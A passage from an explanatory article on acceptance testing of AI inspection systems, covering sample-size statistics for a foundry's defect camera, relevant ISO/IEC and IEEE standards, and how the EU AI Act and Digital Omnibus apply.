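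The Digital Transformation Agency warns that a small change of settings, harmless in ordinary software, can matter a great deal in an AI system. It recommends running the old and new versions on the same historical data. Hospitals that use AI to outline organs for radiotherapy do something similar, and Barati, Duan and colleagues, in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, advise them to keep their own benchmark data for this purpose. But stored pictures can't reveal the effect of a new lens, since the old lens took them. The retest has to fit the change:

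| Change | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or processor | Replay stored site images on both versions, then run some sealed castings |
| New camera, lens, lamp or image processing | Photograph the labelled castings again |
| New alloy, product or release agent | Collect and label new castings |
| New definition of a defect | Relabel the castings and set a new cut-off |
| Reject rate shifts without a known cause | Inspect a random sample, then choose one of the above |

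For the warehouse, the equivalents are a new model version, a new scanner, a sender with an unfamiliar layout and a new meaning of "quantity".

If a retest leads to a new cut-off, the foundry needs to test again on fresh castings before relying on the result. It should also test at fixed intervals, as Australian agencies must, because lamps age too slowly for anyone to report it as a change. The contract should require each side to tell the other about changes it makes, because the supplier may not know about a new release agent and the foundry may not know about a software update.

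## How many samples the decision needs

Suppose the camera misses 4 of the 200 defective castings in the crate. That is exactly 2%, so it meets the acceptance limit and the foundry pays. But a different 200 castings might have produced one miss, or seven. A camera that misses 3% of defects in the long run has a 28% chance of missing four or fewer out of 200, and one that misses 4% still has a chance of about 10%. (All figures for the foundry and the warehouse below are invented.)

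The test only estimates the true miss rate, which is the long-run rate in production. A contract that says "at most 2%" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the sample or to production. The draft ISO/IEC standard also compares the measured result directly with the limit. Four misses in 200, or 2%, show with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 4.5%. If the foundry's costs require 2% in production, it needs a stricter rule or more castings in the test.

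### Two risks and two numbers

Buyers of screws or resistors face the same problem when they accept or reject a whole lot after checking a sample. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines two risks for such plans. For the camera, the supplier's risk is the chance that a good enough system fails the test, and the customer's risk is the chance that an inadequate one passes. NIST gives 1% to 20% as typical values for both.

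The supplier's risk and the customer's risk each refer to a particular true miss rate, but a contract with a single limit names only one rate. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for planners of US military tests, shows that the two risks then add up to 100%. A camera with a true miss rate of exactly 2% is on the border between good enough and inadequate, so its chance of failing the test is the supplier's risk and its chance of passing is the customer's risk. With four misses allowed in 200, these are 37% and 63%. Any change to the test that lowers one risk raises the other by the same amount.

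Truett's remedy is to set two levels of quality, one that should pass and one that should fail. The foundry might want a camera that misses 2% or more to fail at least 95% of the time. The supplier might want a camera that misses 0.5% to pass at least 90% of the time. For cameras between the two levels, the result depends largely on chance, and both sides have to accept that.

### The zero-failure rule

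The smallest test that protects the foundry allows no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the camera catches one defect with probability 1 − p and n independent defects in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a camera at the limit, this chance should be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Defective castings, all of which the camera must catch |
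|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of castings required is about 3 / p. A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many castings, while raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) use the same formula for laser-scanner systems that detect cars and explain that it gives a lower bound for a very broad class of tests. A supplier who offers to prove a 2% miss rate with 60 castings must therefore be relying on an additional assumption, and the foundry should ask what it is.

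The 95% applies to the test rather than to any camera that passes it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that such a test limits how often an inadequate system passes, but doesn't show how good a system that passed is. Suppose half the cameras on the market miss 1% of defects and the other half miss 3%. The 149-casting test passes 22% of the first group and 1% of the second, so about 95% of the cameras that pass are from the first group. If only one camera in ten on the market misses 1%, and the rest miss 3%, that figure falls to 70%.

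Under this rule, a camera that truly misses 1% of defects, half of what the contract allows, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss no more than about one defect in 2,900. A single good casting wrongly labelled "defective" will usually make the camera fail too.

### Allowing some misses

The parties can test more castings and allow a few misses. With n defective castings and up to c misses, the chance of passing is

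P(pass) = sum over k from 0 to c of [ways to choose k castings from n] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For each number of allowed misses, c, the parties find the smallest number of castings, n, that lets a camera with a 2% miss rate pass at most 5% of the time. They need 149 castings if they allow no misses, 236 for one, 313 for two, 386 for three and 456 for four. The plan with 456 castings is the smallest of these that also passes a camera with a 0.5% miss rate at least 90% of the time. If the supplier wants the same assurance for a camera that misses 1%, the parties need 1,271 castings and can allow 17 misses.

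A graph of the chance of passing against the true miss rate is an operating characteristic curve. In table form, the curves for four plans look like this:

| True miss rate | 200 castings, up to 4 misses | 149 castings, no misses | 456 castings, up to 4 misses | 1,271 castings, up to 17 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 95% | 22% | 52% | 91% |
| 2% | 63% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
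| 3% | 28% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A perfect test would pass every camera below 2% and fail every camera above it. Testing more castings makes the curve steeper and closer to that ideal. The first plan suits the supplier and the second suits the customer, but neither separates good cameras from bad ones very well.

The number of castings depends mostly on the gap between the quality that should pass and the quality that should fail. In Truett's example, a system that succeeds 90% of the time should pass and one that succeeds 80% of the time should fail, with a 10% risk of a wrong decision in each case. That takes 86 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. If a system that succeeds 85% of the time should also fail, the test takes 288 trials. A supplier whose pilot camera missed about 0.5% of defects can sign the 456-casting plan with some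 confidence. A supplier whose camera missed 1% should insist on the larger test or a looser limit, because it has close to an even chance of failing under the smaller plan.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers a shortcut based on a margin of error:

n = z² × expected miss rate / (margin)²

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, an expected miss rate of 1% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 384. The system passes if its measured miss rate is below the limit minus the margin, which is 1% here. This rule protects the customer, but a camera with a true miss rate of 1% will pass slightly less than half the time. The formula doesn't include the supplier's risk, so a supplier should calculate that risk before agreeing to the sample size.

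Good castings are plentiful, so the parties can test 2,000 of them and allow 47 false rejects. A camera with a true false-reject rate at the 3% limit will then pass at most 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% will pass almost 90% of the time. One inspector can check the labels in a week at 400 castings a day.

### Waiting for defects in dim light

Dim light covers 10% of production, so about 10 of the day's 100 defective castings pass the camera in dim light. Collecting 149 of them takes 15 days, and collecting 456 takes 46. Turned castings are half as common, so both waits double. The four difficulties of the sixth combined test run coincide on about one casting a day, and only one casting in a hundred is defective, so the foundry would wait about 40 years for 149 defective castings with all four difficulties.

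There are four ways to shorten the wait, and each replaces some of the waiting with an assumption.

**Seeded defects.** The testers dim the lamps and run castings with known defects past the camera. At five seconds each, 456 castings take 38 minutes. The test assumes that the catalogued defects resemble those on the line and that the staged light resembles real dim light. It also changes the mix of conditions. Patel and Jung accept this for their rare conditions because extra recordings in rain, though they distort the average over all weather, supply the cases needed to judge performance in rain. To get an overall miss rate as well, the foundry has to weight each condition's result by that condition's share of production.

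**Pooled conditions.** The parties could divide the 456 castings equally among the twelve conditions, 38 in each, and allow four misses in total. This assumes that the camera performs about equally well in all of them, or that only the average matters. A camera that misses 0.2% of defects in eleven conditions and 8% in dim light, four times the limit, would pass the pooled test about two times in three. For this reason, Truett restricts the whole method to tasks repeated under the same conditions. Pooling makes more sense for conditions that differ little, such as valve bodies 1 and 2 in the same light.

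**Sequential tests.** The testers can decide after each casting whether to accept, reject or continue. In the best-known version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, they keep a running score that compares the two levels of quality:

- for each defect caught, add ln(0.995 / 0.98) = 0.0152
- for each defect missed, add ln(0.005 / 0.02) = −1.386

The camera passes when the score reaches ln(1 / 0.05), or 3.00, and fails when it drops to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25. A camera with no misses passes after 198 castings, and one with a single miss passes after 290. A camera with two misses fails immediately if the second comes within the first 36 castings, and otherwise passes after 382. The test averages a little over 300 castings for a camera that misses 0.5% and about 200 for one that misses 2%. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, cites the classical result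 that no other sequential test with the same error probabilities needs fewer trials on average at the two chosen miss rates.

The 198 castings exceed the 149 that the zero-failure rule requires, so the test saves no castings when the camera is flawless. Betschinske and colleagues see the main advantage as the freedom to stop at any point, which helps when a few misses occur. They warn that the test protects the customer only if the worse of the two levels in the formula is no worse than the acceptance limit, and they found a published proposal for testing driver assistance that breaks this rule. NIST mentions the practical drawback that nobody knows in advance how much testing a day will bring. The foundry has to prepare for more than 456 castings, even if it will seldom use them.

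If the parties prefer to keep a fixed plan, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, describe a way to end the test early. After each observation, the testers calculate the chance that the full test would end in a pass, assuming the camera is no better than the limit on the remaining castings. They stop once that chance is high enough. More simply, testers using the 456-casting plan can stop after the fifth miss, because the camera has then failed whatever the remaining results.

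It generally takes fewer castings to prove that a camera fails than to prove that it passes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that auditors who choose each case based on earlier results can sometimes reach rigorous conclusions from as few as 20 observations. Five misses in the first 20 randomly drawn castings would be more than enough to reject the camera. But 20 catches in a row prove very little, since a camera at the 2% limit would catch all 20 about two times out of three.

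**Prior evidence from the factory.** Suppose the camera caught every defect in a large factory test, and the parties agree to count this as 100 catches at the site. In a Bayesian calculation that starts with every miss rate equally likely, the camera then needs only 48 more catches, with no misses, for a 95% probability that its miss rate is below 2%. This assumes that factory castings are as informative about the camera's performance at the site as site castings are, which the site test was meant to check. If the factory result is uninformative about performance under the foundry's lamps, a camera that misses 2% of defects there still has a 38% chance of passing the 48-casting test.

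Betschinske and colleagues know of no standard method for converting earlier evidence into a starting assumption, and they add that small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably. Until such a method exists, they recommend a neutral starting assumption. Factory results are still useful for choosing the plan, because the supplier can use them to estimate the true miss rate it can expect to reach.

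### Ten pictures of one casting

A supplier who has only 15 defective castings may photograph each from ten angles and report 150 catches out of 150. That looks like enough to satisfy the zero-failure rule. But if the camera can see a large pore from one angle, it can probably see it from the other nine, so the later pictures add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

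design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of pictures / design effect

Here m is the number of pictures per casting, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same casting, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 150 pictures are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Eighteen catches in a row show only that the miss rate is below about 15%. To get the equivalent of 149 independent pictures with ten pictures per casting, the supplier would need 123 castings. That is 26 fewer castings than with one picture each, but it requires over a thousand more pictures.

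The correlation is hard to know beforehand, and a test without misses can't reveal it, so the safest rule is to count castings. If several castings share a mould flaw, even that count may overstate the number of independent samples, and the parties should count production batches or spread the sample over many batches.

Patel and Jung's results show how much the choice of unit can matter. They set error limits for their detectors and checked whether the detectors stayed within them when conditions such as distance or weather changed. One of their two data sets has 6,019 validation frames, but these come from only 150 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames show the same cars from nearly the same position. Of 240 comparisons, 168 had a clear outcome when they counted each frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted scenes and drives. At a limit of 1%, they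 needed at least 299 independent units just to choose a setting for the detector, so 150 scenes were too few.

The warehouse has the same problem with delivery notes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns against treating pages of one bank statement, or invoices made from one supplier's template, as independent trials. If readings were independent, the warehouse would need 1,497 correct ones in a row for its limit of 0.2% wrong quantities, which is less than the 2,000 quantities it receives in a day. But each note has five quantities, and with a correlation of 0.3 between them the design effect is 2.2, which raises the number to about 3,300 quantities on 659 notes. If half of those notes come from the same sender, the evidence about other senders is weaker still. Running one note through the model ten times measures the model's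 consistency, but it still counts as only one note in the sample.

### Several conditions at once

A camera with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent conditions has a 0.95⁶ = 74% chance of passing all six. With twelve conditions, the chance falls to 54%. The supplier's risk in each condition therefore has to be much smaller than either side would think from looking at one condition alone.

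Under the 456-casting plan, a camera that misses 0.5% of defects in every condition passes a single condition 92% of the time but all twelve only 36% of the time. To pass all twelve 90% of the time, it would have to miss no more than about 0.27% of defects. Under the 149-casting plan, even a camera that misses 0.1% of defects passes all twelve only about 17% of the time. The camera must also pass twelve tests for false rejects.

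These figures assume that the results are independent. If the testers run the same castings through every condition, a faint pore is likely to cause failures under several of them, which raises the camera's chance of passing them all. For the six conditions, that chance is then between 74% and 95%. The supplier can calculate it more precisely from the pilot's results. If it is too low, the parties can test more castings or drop conditions that hardly differ. They could also agree on a limit of 2% for all conditions together and a looser limit, such as 5%, for each one.

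Adding tests does not raise the customer's risk if the camera has to pass every condition. A camera that is inadequate in dim light must still pass the dim-light test, so its chance of being accepted is at most 5%. Lonkar, and Patel and Jung, nevertheless advise dividing the 5% by the number of verdicts. Their advice is meant for claims that must all hold at once, and a customer needs that protection when it relies on the conditions separately. For example, if the camera fails in most conditions, the foundry might decide to use it only in those it passed. If the camera is at the 2% limit in all twelve, there is a 46% chance that it has passed at least one of them by luck.

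Dividing 5% by twelve raises the zero-failure number from 149 to 272 per condition. The increase is modest because the number of castings grows only logarithmically as the error probability shrinks. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that may decline to answer, divides the 5% among 315 checks. For an error limit of 5%, this raises the required number of error-free cases from 59 to only 171.

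### Repeated and extended tests

The two repeats that the foundry allows give an inadequate camera two more chances to pass by luck. If a camera at the 2% limit has a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests, the customer's risk of accepting it rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The foundry can bring the total back to 5% by requiring 202 catches in a row at each attempt instead of 149. This calculation assumes that the supplier doesn't improve the camera between tests. A repair that does improve it also makes a pass more likely, but the foundry can't tell from the test result alone whether the camera passed because of the repair or by luck.

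Extending a test also raises the risk, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose the camera misses one of 149 castings. The supplier correctly points out that a plan with 236 castings and one permitted miss also has a customer's risk of 5%, and proposes testing another 87. But the camera would already have passed if it had caught the first 149. With two chances to pass, a camera that misses 2% of castings passes 7.5% of the time, and a further extension to 313 castings would increase that. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a fixed test once it has been run.

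If the parties want a second chance of this kind, they can write it into the plan from the start. NIST describes double sampling plans, in which the first sample leads to acceptance, rejection or a second sample. If a second sample is taken, the decision uses both. The parties choose the sample sizes and acceptance limits so that the two stages together keep to the agreed risks.

### Two German standards for inspection systems

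Engineers who buy image-processing systems can consult the German guideline *Acceptance test of classifying machine vision systems* (VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3.1, 2020), which compares four procedures. According to its abstract, it helps users and suppliers choose and specify a suitable one.

The first procedure bases the decision on an agreed acceptance sample, much like the foundry's crate. The second, a hypothesis test with a sampling plan, is the closest match to the plans above, and an annex shows how to calculate the sample size and acceptance limit. The other two analyse how sharply the system separates the classes and how the measured features are distributed. A further procedure assesses separation using relatively few sample parts.

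Scores can give more information per casting than a count of misses. Suppose 30 defective castings have an average score of 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the decision cut-off is 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 0.13% of defects score below the cut-off. If the camera catches all 30, the count alone shows only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. The lower estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, which 30 castings can't confirm for the lowest scores, where the misses occur. If one defect in fifty is a crack that scores 40, the true miss rate is at least 2%, but more than half of all samples of 30 would contain no such crack. Scores are therefore useful for spotting a camera with little margin, but are weaker evidence that a camera meets a strict limit.

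VDI/VDE/VDMA's *Surface inspection systems in flat steel production* (2024), Part 4.2, exists because the methods of Part 3.1 are impractical for steel strip. According to Jens Brandenburger, who chaired the working group and is quoted in *Evaluation of the Classification Performance of Surface Inspection Systems* (2023), a strip of tinplate may be 15 km long and pass the cameras at up to 54 km/h, with perhaps 200,000 events such as scratches and stains on it. Nobody can give each event a true label. Many can't be assigned clearly to one class, many don't affect quality, and a strip may count as good even with some defects. Steelmakers also sort strips into several grades instead of just good and bad, and they can't set samples aside to measure again later.

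Part 4.2 therefore uses samples of the system's own classifications. In an example from the article that quotes Brandenburger, a person checks 1,000 pictures that the system has classified as scratches and finds that three are really cracks. The next 1,000 might contain two such errors, or five. If the pictures are a random sample, a binomial calculation like the ones above shows with 95% confidence that at least 99.2% of the pictures the system classifies as scratches are classified correctly. The calculation doesn't show how many scratches the system has put in another class or overlooked, so the guideline treats recall separately from precision.

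VDI/VDE/VDMA considers the method of Part 4.2 suitable for other tasks with too many events to check one by one. Part 3.1 is the better starting point for the foundry, because somebody can measure each casting under a microscope, label it as good or defective and keep it in a crate.

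## Standards and laws a purchaser can rely on

The foundry can cite the German guideline for its sampling plan, but its contract also needs agreed terms, a metric, rules for the test data and a form for the report. Several standards deal with these, and EU law adds duties for some systems. None of them sets a miss rate for castings. (All figures for the foundry and the warehouse below are invented.)

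A standard binds a supplier only if the contract names it or a law makes it compulsory, and the customer's rights then depend on the wording. For example, the claim "robustness tested according to ISO/IEC 24029" on a data sheet could mean that the supplier picked a method from an overview, proved a property for a few images, or ran a statistical test from an unfinished draft, because the series contains all three.

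A useful reference to a standard in a contract gives the standard's number, part and year, states the supplier's duty, and adds the values that the standard leaves open. Without a year, a new edition published between signing and testing could change the supplier's obligations. In ISO's own documents, a dated reference means only that edition and an undated one means the latest, and a contract can adopt the same rule.

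The letters in front of the number matter too:

| Letters | Kind of document | Use in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | International Standard | Cite with the year |
| TS | Technical specification, for subjects still developing | Cite with the year |
| TR | Technical report, which informs but sets no requirements | Background only |
| DIS | Draft International Standard, open to change | Write the duties you want into the contract |

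In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, the draft on statistical robustness tests requires a test of combined disturbances but only recommends statistical checks after a network moves to different hardware. A supplier could skip those checks and still comply. If the foundry wants the supplier to replay factory images on the installed machine, the contract has to require it.

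### The ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness

**Part 1** (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report, published in March 2021, that gives background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It describes a typical workflow and classifies the methods. A purchaser can use it to look up a method that a supplier mentions, but nobody can check a claim that a system was "tested according to Part 1".

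**Part 2** covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. ISO/IEC (2023) gives the example of checking whether a network that labels a picture "car" would change the label if the value of an arbitrary pixel changed. For a given network and picture, the answer is yes or no, and a formal method is used to look for it without testing every possible change.

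A toy system shows how this works. It compares the brightness of a casting's surface, s, with that of a dark spot, p, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 150 × (s − p)

The system gives the casting a score of 150 × (s − p) and rejects it if the score is above 50. With s = 0.70 and p = 0.30, the score is 60. If a flickering lamp can change each value by up to 0.02, the lowest possible score is 150 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 54, which proves that the system rejects this casting under every such change. If each value can change by up to 0.05, the score can fall to 150 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 45. The pair s = 0.65 and p = 0.35 is a counterexample, because the system does not reject the casting at those values.

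A third possible outcome is an inconclusive result. A real network has far more steps, and some methods calculate with ranges that become wider than necessary. Such a method may give 45 as the lowest possible score when the score can't fall below 52. The tester then has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A proof can rule out failures that no amount of testing can, because a verdict that holds through a thousand small changes in brightness could still change with the next one. But a proof rarely settles acceptance at a site. A formal method needs a mathematical description of the disturbance, and nobody has a good one for a smeared lens or a film of release agent. If each proof covers changes to one picture, proofs for 200 castings are still evidence from a sample of 200. A proof of stability, like a stability test, also doesn't show that the verdict is right.

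ISO/IEC says that formal methods can be hard to apply to large systems, and it wrote Part 2 of its 24029 standard for developers. A purchaser could still cite Part 2 for a narrow requirement, as in this invented clause: "The supplier must use a method from ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 to prove that, for each of the 200 catalogued castings, changing pixel values by up to 2% doesn't alter the verdict."

**Part 3**, on statistical methods, is much closer to an acceptance test. Its main duties leave a lot for the foundry and its supplier to settle:

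| Subject | What ISO's draft requires | What the parties still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A written domain and the disturbances the system should withstand | Which disturbances, and how severe |
| Metric | One that suits the task | Which one |
| Limit | A figure set before the test, with reasons | The figure |
| Data | Sets that represent the domain, with reasons for the choice | The source, and who holds them |
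| Test | Disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Which combinations, and how many samples |
| Operation | Regular checks against the same limits | How often, according to the risk |

Besides the performance drop, the draft includes measures such as the share of test cases that fail. Testers can also estimate the probability that the system violates a robustness requirement and compare it with a limit set beforehand. Two further methods are less suitable for a contract: estimating the smallest disturbance that could change a verdict, and analysing the geometry of the network's outputs. ISO recommends using these only to compare models. A supplier's score from either could help the foundry choose between three cameras, but it could not replace an acceptance limit.

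The draft counts a system as robust if its failure rate is *lower than* the limit, while the foundry's contract allows a miss rate of *at most* 2%. A camera that misses 4 of 200 defects, exactly 2%, would therefore pass under the contract and fail under the draft's rule. If a contract cites the draft, it should state which wording takes priority.

The draft has no rule for the number of samples, which is its main weakness for a purchaser. A supplier could run ten defective castings past the camera in dim light, find all ten defects and report a failure rate of zero. A camera that misses 20% of defects would also find all ten about one time in nine. The foundry could object that ten castings don't represent its production, since the draft requires representative data, but it couldn't cite a required number.

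If a system keeps learning, its robustness must also be assessed on the new and the previous data, and the results must be kept. For a camera that has adapted to the lighter alloy, the comparison would show whether it has become worse on the standard alloy.

ISO still listed ISO/IEC 24029-3 as a Draft International Standard after the vote on it closed on 28 April 2026. Nobody may refer to such a draft as an International Standard, so a certificate of "conformity with the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3" would be wrong at that stage. A purchaser should check the current status in ISO's catalogue before signing.

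Until the standard is published, the safest course is to write the duties into the contract and mention the draft only as their source. A clause could read, "The supplier records the domain, the limits, the test data and the reasons for choosing them, following draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 of 8 December 2025. Annex 2 of this contract contains the limits and the number of castings."

### Test plans, quality terms, metrics and data

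Purchasers can plan the acceptance test with the help of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies the general software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI and uses a system's risks to identify suitable tests.

Suppose the foundry expects dim light to raise the miss rate by ten percentage points and turned castings to raise it by four. About 10 defective castings a day arrive in dim light and 5 arrive turned, and each miss costs 200 euros:

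dim light: 10 × 0.10 × 200 euros = 200 euros a day

turned castings: 5 × 0.04 × 200 euros = 40 euros a day

If time is short, the parties should test the system in dim light first. This ranking depends on guesses about an untested camera, so the parties should correct it after the pilot.

The final draft of the specification, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in the summer of 2025, covers test levels, types of test for data and models, ways of designing test cases, and measures of test coverage. It also explains how to use the documentation templates in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 for AI. This is probably the most useful part to cite, because both sides then know before the test what its records must contain. A sample clause could read: "The supplier documents the test plan, test cases and results according to ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 and the templates in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3."

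Part 8 of the same series deals with generative systems that take text and return text. Part 8 would suit the warehouse if a separate program first turned the scans into text. If the language model reads the scanned image directly, Part 8 may not cover errors in reading the page.

**ISO/IEC 25059** defines quality characteristics for AI systems, intended to provide consistent terms and a list for checking whether stated requirements are complete (ISO/IEC, 2023). Robustness, for example, belongs under reliability. The foundry could compare its contract with the list and notice that the contract has limits for twelve conditions but no rule on who may change the decision cut-off. Such a rule belongs under security. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary of the quality model, defines security partly as giving each person the right level of access.

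The list sets no required level of reliability or security, so a contract that only demands "quality according to ISO/IEC 25059" adds very little. A companion document contains quality measures, and ISO/IEC is preparing a replacement for its 2024 edition. A second edition of 25059 is also in preparation, so a reference should include the year 2023 if the parties mean the first edition.

**ISO/IEC TS 4213** (ISO/IEC, 2022) specifies ways to measure how well a system classifies. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2022 edition in 2025 but plans to replace it. The draft of the next edition adds other tasks, including regression (predicting a number). The foundry's camera sorts castings into two classes, so the 2022 edition covers its task. The contract should still give the formulas for the miss rate and the false-reject rate.

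The matching document for the warehouse would be ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, showed it as still under development in July 2026. A European standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281, was also unfinished. The warehouse therefore has to define for itself when a quantity counts as correct.

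The **ISO/IEC 5259** series covers data quality for machine learning, and ISO's robustness draft refers to it for detailed guidance. A purchaser could cite it when asking for records of where the test images came from and how people labelled them. The citation should specify which part of the series applies and which records are wanted, because "data according to ISO/IEC 5259" leaves both open. The parties have to agree separately on how many cracks the test set contains and who keeps it sealed.

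### IEEE 3119 and rules for public buyers

IEEE 3119-2025 deals with the purchase itself. IEEE (2025) published the 177-page standard in May 2025 to help procurement teams reduce the risks of buying AI. IEEE describes five process steps, which a foundry could apply as follows:

| Step in IEEE 3119 | What the foundry could do |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | Measure how many defects its inspectors miss, and what the misses cost |
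| Preparing the solicitation | Describe its own hall before reading any data sheet |
| Evaluating vendors and solutions | Compare pilots on its own line |
| Negotiating the contract | Agree on limits, sample sizes and the number of repeats |
| Monitoring the contract | Retest after changes to the camera, lamps or alloys |

The order of the steps is itself useful, because a foundry that skips to the third is again starting from the suppliers' data sheets.

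The standard began as a project that IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, set up in 2021 so that government entities could consider the public interest when they buy AI. Gisele Waters, who chairs the working group, says in IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that older government purchasing models no longer suit technology with such large social effects. Her questions for the group included how AI affects the rights of vulnerable people and how citizens can take part in evaluating it.

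Those questions matter for a system that decides on welfare claims but hardly at all for one that looks for pores in metal, so a foundry can use the five steps and leave out most of the rest. IEEE 3119 would also fit better in the foundry's own purchasing rules than in the contract with the supplier, since most of the steps are the customer's job.

Other texts are written for public buyers. The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI for federal agencies in April 2025. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and M-25-21 requires them to test it before deployment for uses that the memorandum classes as high-impact. Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A private foundry has no duty to follow any of these texts. It can borrow from them, but it would still have to add its own test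 conditions and limits.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most of the standards above have no legal force of their own. The EU's AI Act does, and its Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems and mainly concerns the "provider", normally the supplier.

In the text reproduced by the European Commission, such systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are among the permitted means, so a camera system that routes castings to an inspector when the light is dim could be part of an acceptable solution.

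The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate for a given task, so a supplier could argue that a cheap camera needs to be only as robust as other cheap cameras, and the customer could reply that a better one was possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A purchaser who wants a miss rate of at most 2% should put that number in the contract, even for a high-risk system.

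Paragraph 3 is more useful in practice because it requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it. Article 13 of the Act requires them to state also the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system and any known circumstances that could affect that level. A customer should ask for these instructions before signing. If the instructions give an accuracy of 98% and list poor light as a known problem, the customer can ask what lux level counts as poor and what the miss rate is below it.

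The declared figure can help the foundry judge whether a supplier is worth a pilot, but it doesn't replace the test at the site.

### Whether the camera is high-risk

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two main cases. The first is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. The second is when the system is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

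Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, even if it is part of a regulated product. It does count if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A camera that only sorts castings by surface finish should therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. If it also stopped the belt when it detected a hand near the press, it would have a safety function. The warehouse's model, which copies quantities from delivery notes, has no safety function, and Annex III doesn't list its use.

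Whether the foundry's camera is a safety component is harder to settle if a cracked valve body could make a car's brakes fail. The supplier could argue that it isn't one, because the definition covers a component of a product or an AI system, and the camera stays in the foundry when the car leaves. I think this reading fits the plain wording better than a customer's argument that the camera must be a safety component because a missed crack endangers people. The foundry should still ask a lawyer before relying on either reading.

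The contract can borrow the accuracy disclosure requirement in Article 15 whether or not the system is classed as high-risk. For example, a clause might read: "The supplier will state in the instructions for use the camera's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, as Article 15(3) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 requires for high-risk systems."

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union gives the late arrival of standards and of national authorities as reasons. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would enter into force three days later. The new dates are:

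| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

A supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A customer who buys a lift controller in 2029 could therefore receive one that never had to meet Article 15. The customer should ask when the first unit of that type went on sale and what has changed since. The two sides may well disagree about whether a newly trained model counts as a significant change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

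The Omnibus removes machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15. It must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law.

If a foundry uses AI to protect people near a press or a robot, the contract for that machine should cite the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, and the delegated act once it exists. Any mention of "Annex III" in the contract should include the name of the regulation, because Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, while Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the health and safety requirements.

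### The missing European robustness standard

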